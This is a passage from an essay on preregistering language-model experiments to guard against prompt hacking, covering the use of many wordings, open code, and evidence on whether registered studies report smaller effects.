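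When a cue fails on a new model, retesting the old model on fresh questions helps to explain why. If the cue fails there too, the first result was probably luck. If it works again, the effect is probably real but specific to the old model. Someone, perhaps from outside the team, should write the fresh questions after the researcher registers the plan, so that the researcher can't try them in advance.

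A test on one new model is also weak evidence about models in general. Suppose a cue raises scores by five points on average, but its true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of eight points, as in the earlier multi-model example. The cue would then lower the scores of about 27% of new models. If its average effect were zero, it would still raise scores by five points or more in about 27% of them. Registering a test on the next four eligible models and averaging the results would be better. If the average effect is five points and the models are independent, the chance that the four-model average is negative falls to about 11%.

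Waiting for a new model is a modest delay in fast-moving research. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model in the study, with a median of 10.3 days. The wait would be longer for someone who needed a model from a particular developer, or who needed four new models. Waiting doesn't help when the question is about a model already in use. A regulator who wants to know whether a label manipulates the shopping agent people use today has to test that agent.

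Researchers could also register many plans and publish only the one that succeeds, which would be another form of cue search. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags near-duplicate plans and that the registry OSF eventually makes its registrations public, but these measures help only if someone looks for the missing studies.

### Open code, many wordings and unexpected findings

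In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues offer two other remedies for what they call "prompt hacking". They say researchers should repeat a study with many variations of the prompt, some of them partly outside the researchers' control, and publish all their code.

In their own example, a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They gave GPT-4 different political identities and asked how fair the increase was. They then translated the question into ten languages, and had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions and ten designed to produce different answers. In both sets GPT-4 wrote, left-leaning identities never rated the increases as fairer than right-leaning ones did. The pattern was less consistent in the translations, where liberal identities rated the increases as fairer than moderate ones did, and conservative identities barely differed from moderate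 ones. The search for counterexamples makes the overall pattern more convincing than a single prompt would, although the same model wrote the new versions and answered them.

Thomas and colleagues object that the researcher still chooses which variations to run and report. Vaccaro makes a similar point about code, which lets others reproduce the published experiment but does not reveal the prompts the researcher tried and dropped. Reviewers could test new prompts themselves, but they rarely have the time. Critics benefit from the low cost as much as the original researcher does, whereas a sceptic could not have rerun Bargh's walking experiment for a few dollars. Open code allows such checks as long as the model remains available, while registration provides some protection even if nobody runs them.

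Another objection is that any single registered prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows how much the result can depend on such choices. She proposes registering a set of models, wordings and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, such as the average or the worst case. The conclusion then covers that set, and the researcher cannot drop the combinations that failed.

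Researchers who preregister can still explore and publish surprises, as long as they label them exploratory. Some scientists fear that registration will discourage unexpected discoveries, but this objection is weaker for language models than for human research because experiments on models are cheap and fast. A psychologist may need another year and another grant to confirm a surprising result, while someone who notices that thank-yous affect a model's refund decisions can register a follow-up the same day.

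Vaccaro also answers critics who think preregistration favours significance tests over estimates and predictions. A plan can just as easily commit the researcher to estimating the size of an effect, or to predicting answers to questions set aside for testing.

### Does preregistration lower reported effects?

If preregistration prevents selective analysis, registered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects. Preregistered priming studies fit this pattern, with an average effect close to zero, but most were replications of doubtful findings. Broader comparisons have produced mixed results.

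Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered psychology studies, compared with 0.36 in studies that weren't preregistered. Scheel et al. and Toth et al. found fewer positive results in preregistered work. All three comparisons included registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before the results exist. That reduces publication bias as well as selective analysis, so these comparisons can't show the effect of preregistration alone.

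van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics and found almost identical shares of positive results. The average correlation was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, a difference that was not significant. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which it does not show. It did find that preregistered studies were larger, with a median sample of 216 against 116, and more often based their sample size on a calculation of power.

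In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) found a large difference in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. They examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to nearly all of them. Researchers cannot hide or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
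|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% |

Parapsychology is informative because psychic abilities probably do not exist, so most positive results are likely to be false. Wiseman and Watt argue that registries work only when they involve scrutiny and transparency. Their data are consistent with this, but the researchers who chose to register may have run better studies anyway. Thirteen of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had returned no results or been discontinued, which could hide some failures. Even the 16% rate of positive results is higher than the 5% expected by chance if there is no effect. Registration also cannot fix flaws such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses.

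Evidence from economics also suggests that the content of the plan matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of selective analysis, but registration alone made no meaningful difference.

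A detailed plan is of limited use if nobody compares it with the paper. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Studies in several fields have found that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Their program, also called RegCheck, finds corresponding passages in a plan and a paper and has a language model judge whether they agree. It shows the original passages so that a person can check each judgement.

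Much of this checking could be simpler for experiments on language models. A researcher can register the program that sends the prompts, scores the replies and calculates the result, and someone else can run it when the next eligible model appears. A reviewer would only have to compare the program's output with the published numbers, and any change to the code would be visible.
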